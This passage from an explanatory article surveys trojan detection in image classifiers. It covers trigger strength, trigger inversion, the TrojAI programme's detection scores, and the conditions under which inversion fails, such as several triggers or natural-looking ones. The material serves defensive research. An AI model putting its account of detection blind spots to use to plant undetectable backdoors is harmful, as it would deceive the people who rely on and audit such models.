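the improvement from adding one more example. One extra photograph of a rare dog breed may help the classifier a lot, while one more photograph with a blue sky will hardly matter. To illustrate the definition, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. A defender with only a finished classifier can't measure strength this way, because it requires the training data.

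They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. That is reasonable when the aim is to find the most dangerous weakness. It is less satisfactory when the aim is to find out whether a supplier has tampered with the classifier, since a weaker planted trigger would still be evidence of tampering.

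### What the TrojAI programme concluded

Unlike most defenders, TrojAI's organisers knew which models they had poisoned. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods achieved acceptable results in more than half of the programme's rounds. In the five image-classification rounds for which they list results, the best inversion method had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. Like DISTIL's scores, these measure how well a method detects poisoned models, not how closely the recovered image resembles the planted trigger.

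The report also lists limits of inversion. The method usually assumes that the trigger has a small, consistent effect on the network's internal features. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like a normal part of the data, and it takes careful tuning. The report recommends combining inversion with other kinds of detection. In one image-classification round, combining detectors from three teams gave better results than combining detectors from any single team.

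The programme did not fully solve the problem of natural weaknesses. The patch experiments suggested that planted triggers are usually stronger and more reliable, and the organisers decided that their "clean" and "poisoned" labels were still sound. But that comparison used triggers designed to work almost every time. The forks and other everyday objects in Casper and colleagues' benchmark had ASRs below 50%, so strength alone would be a poor way to distinguish them from natural weaknesses. Reese and colleagues leave the problem of reliably telling malicious trojans from natural vulnerabilities to future research.
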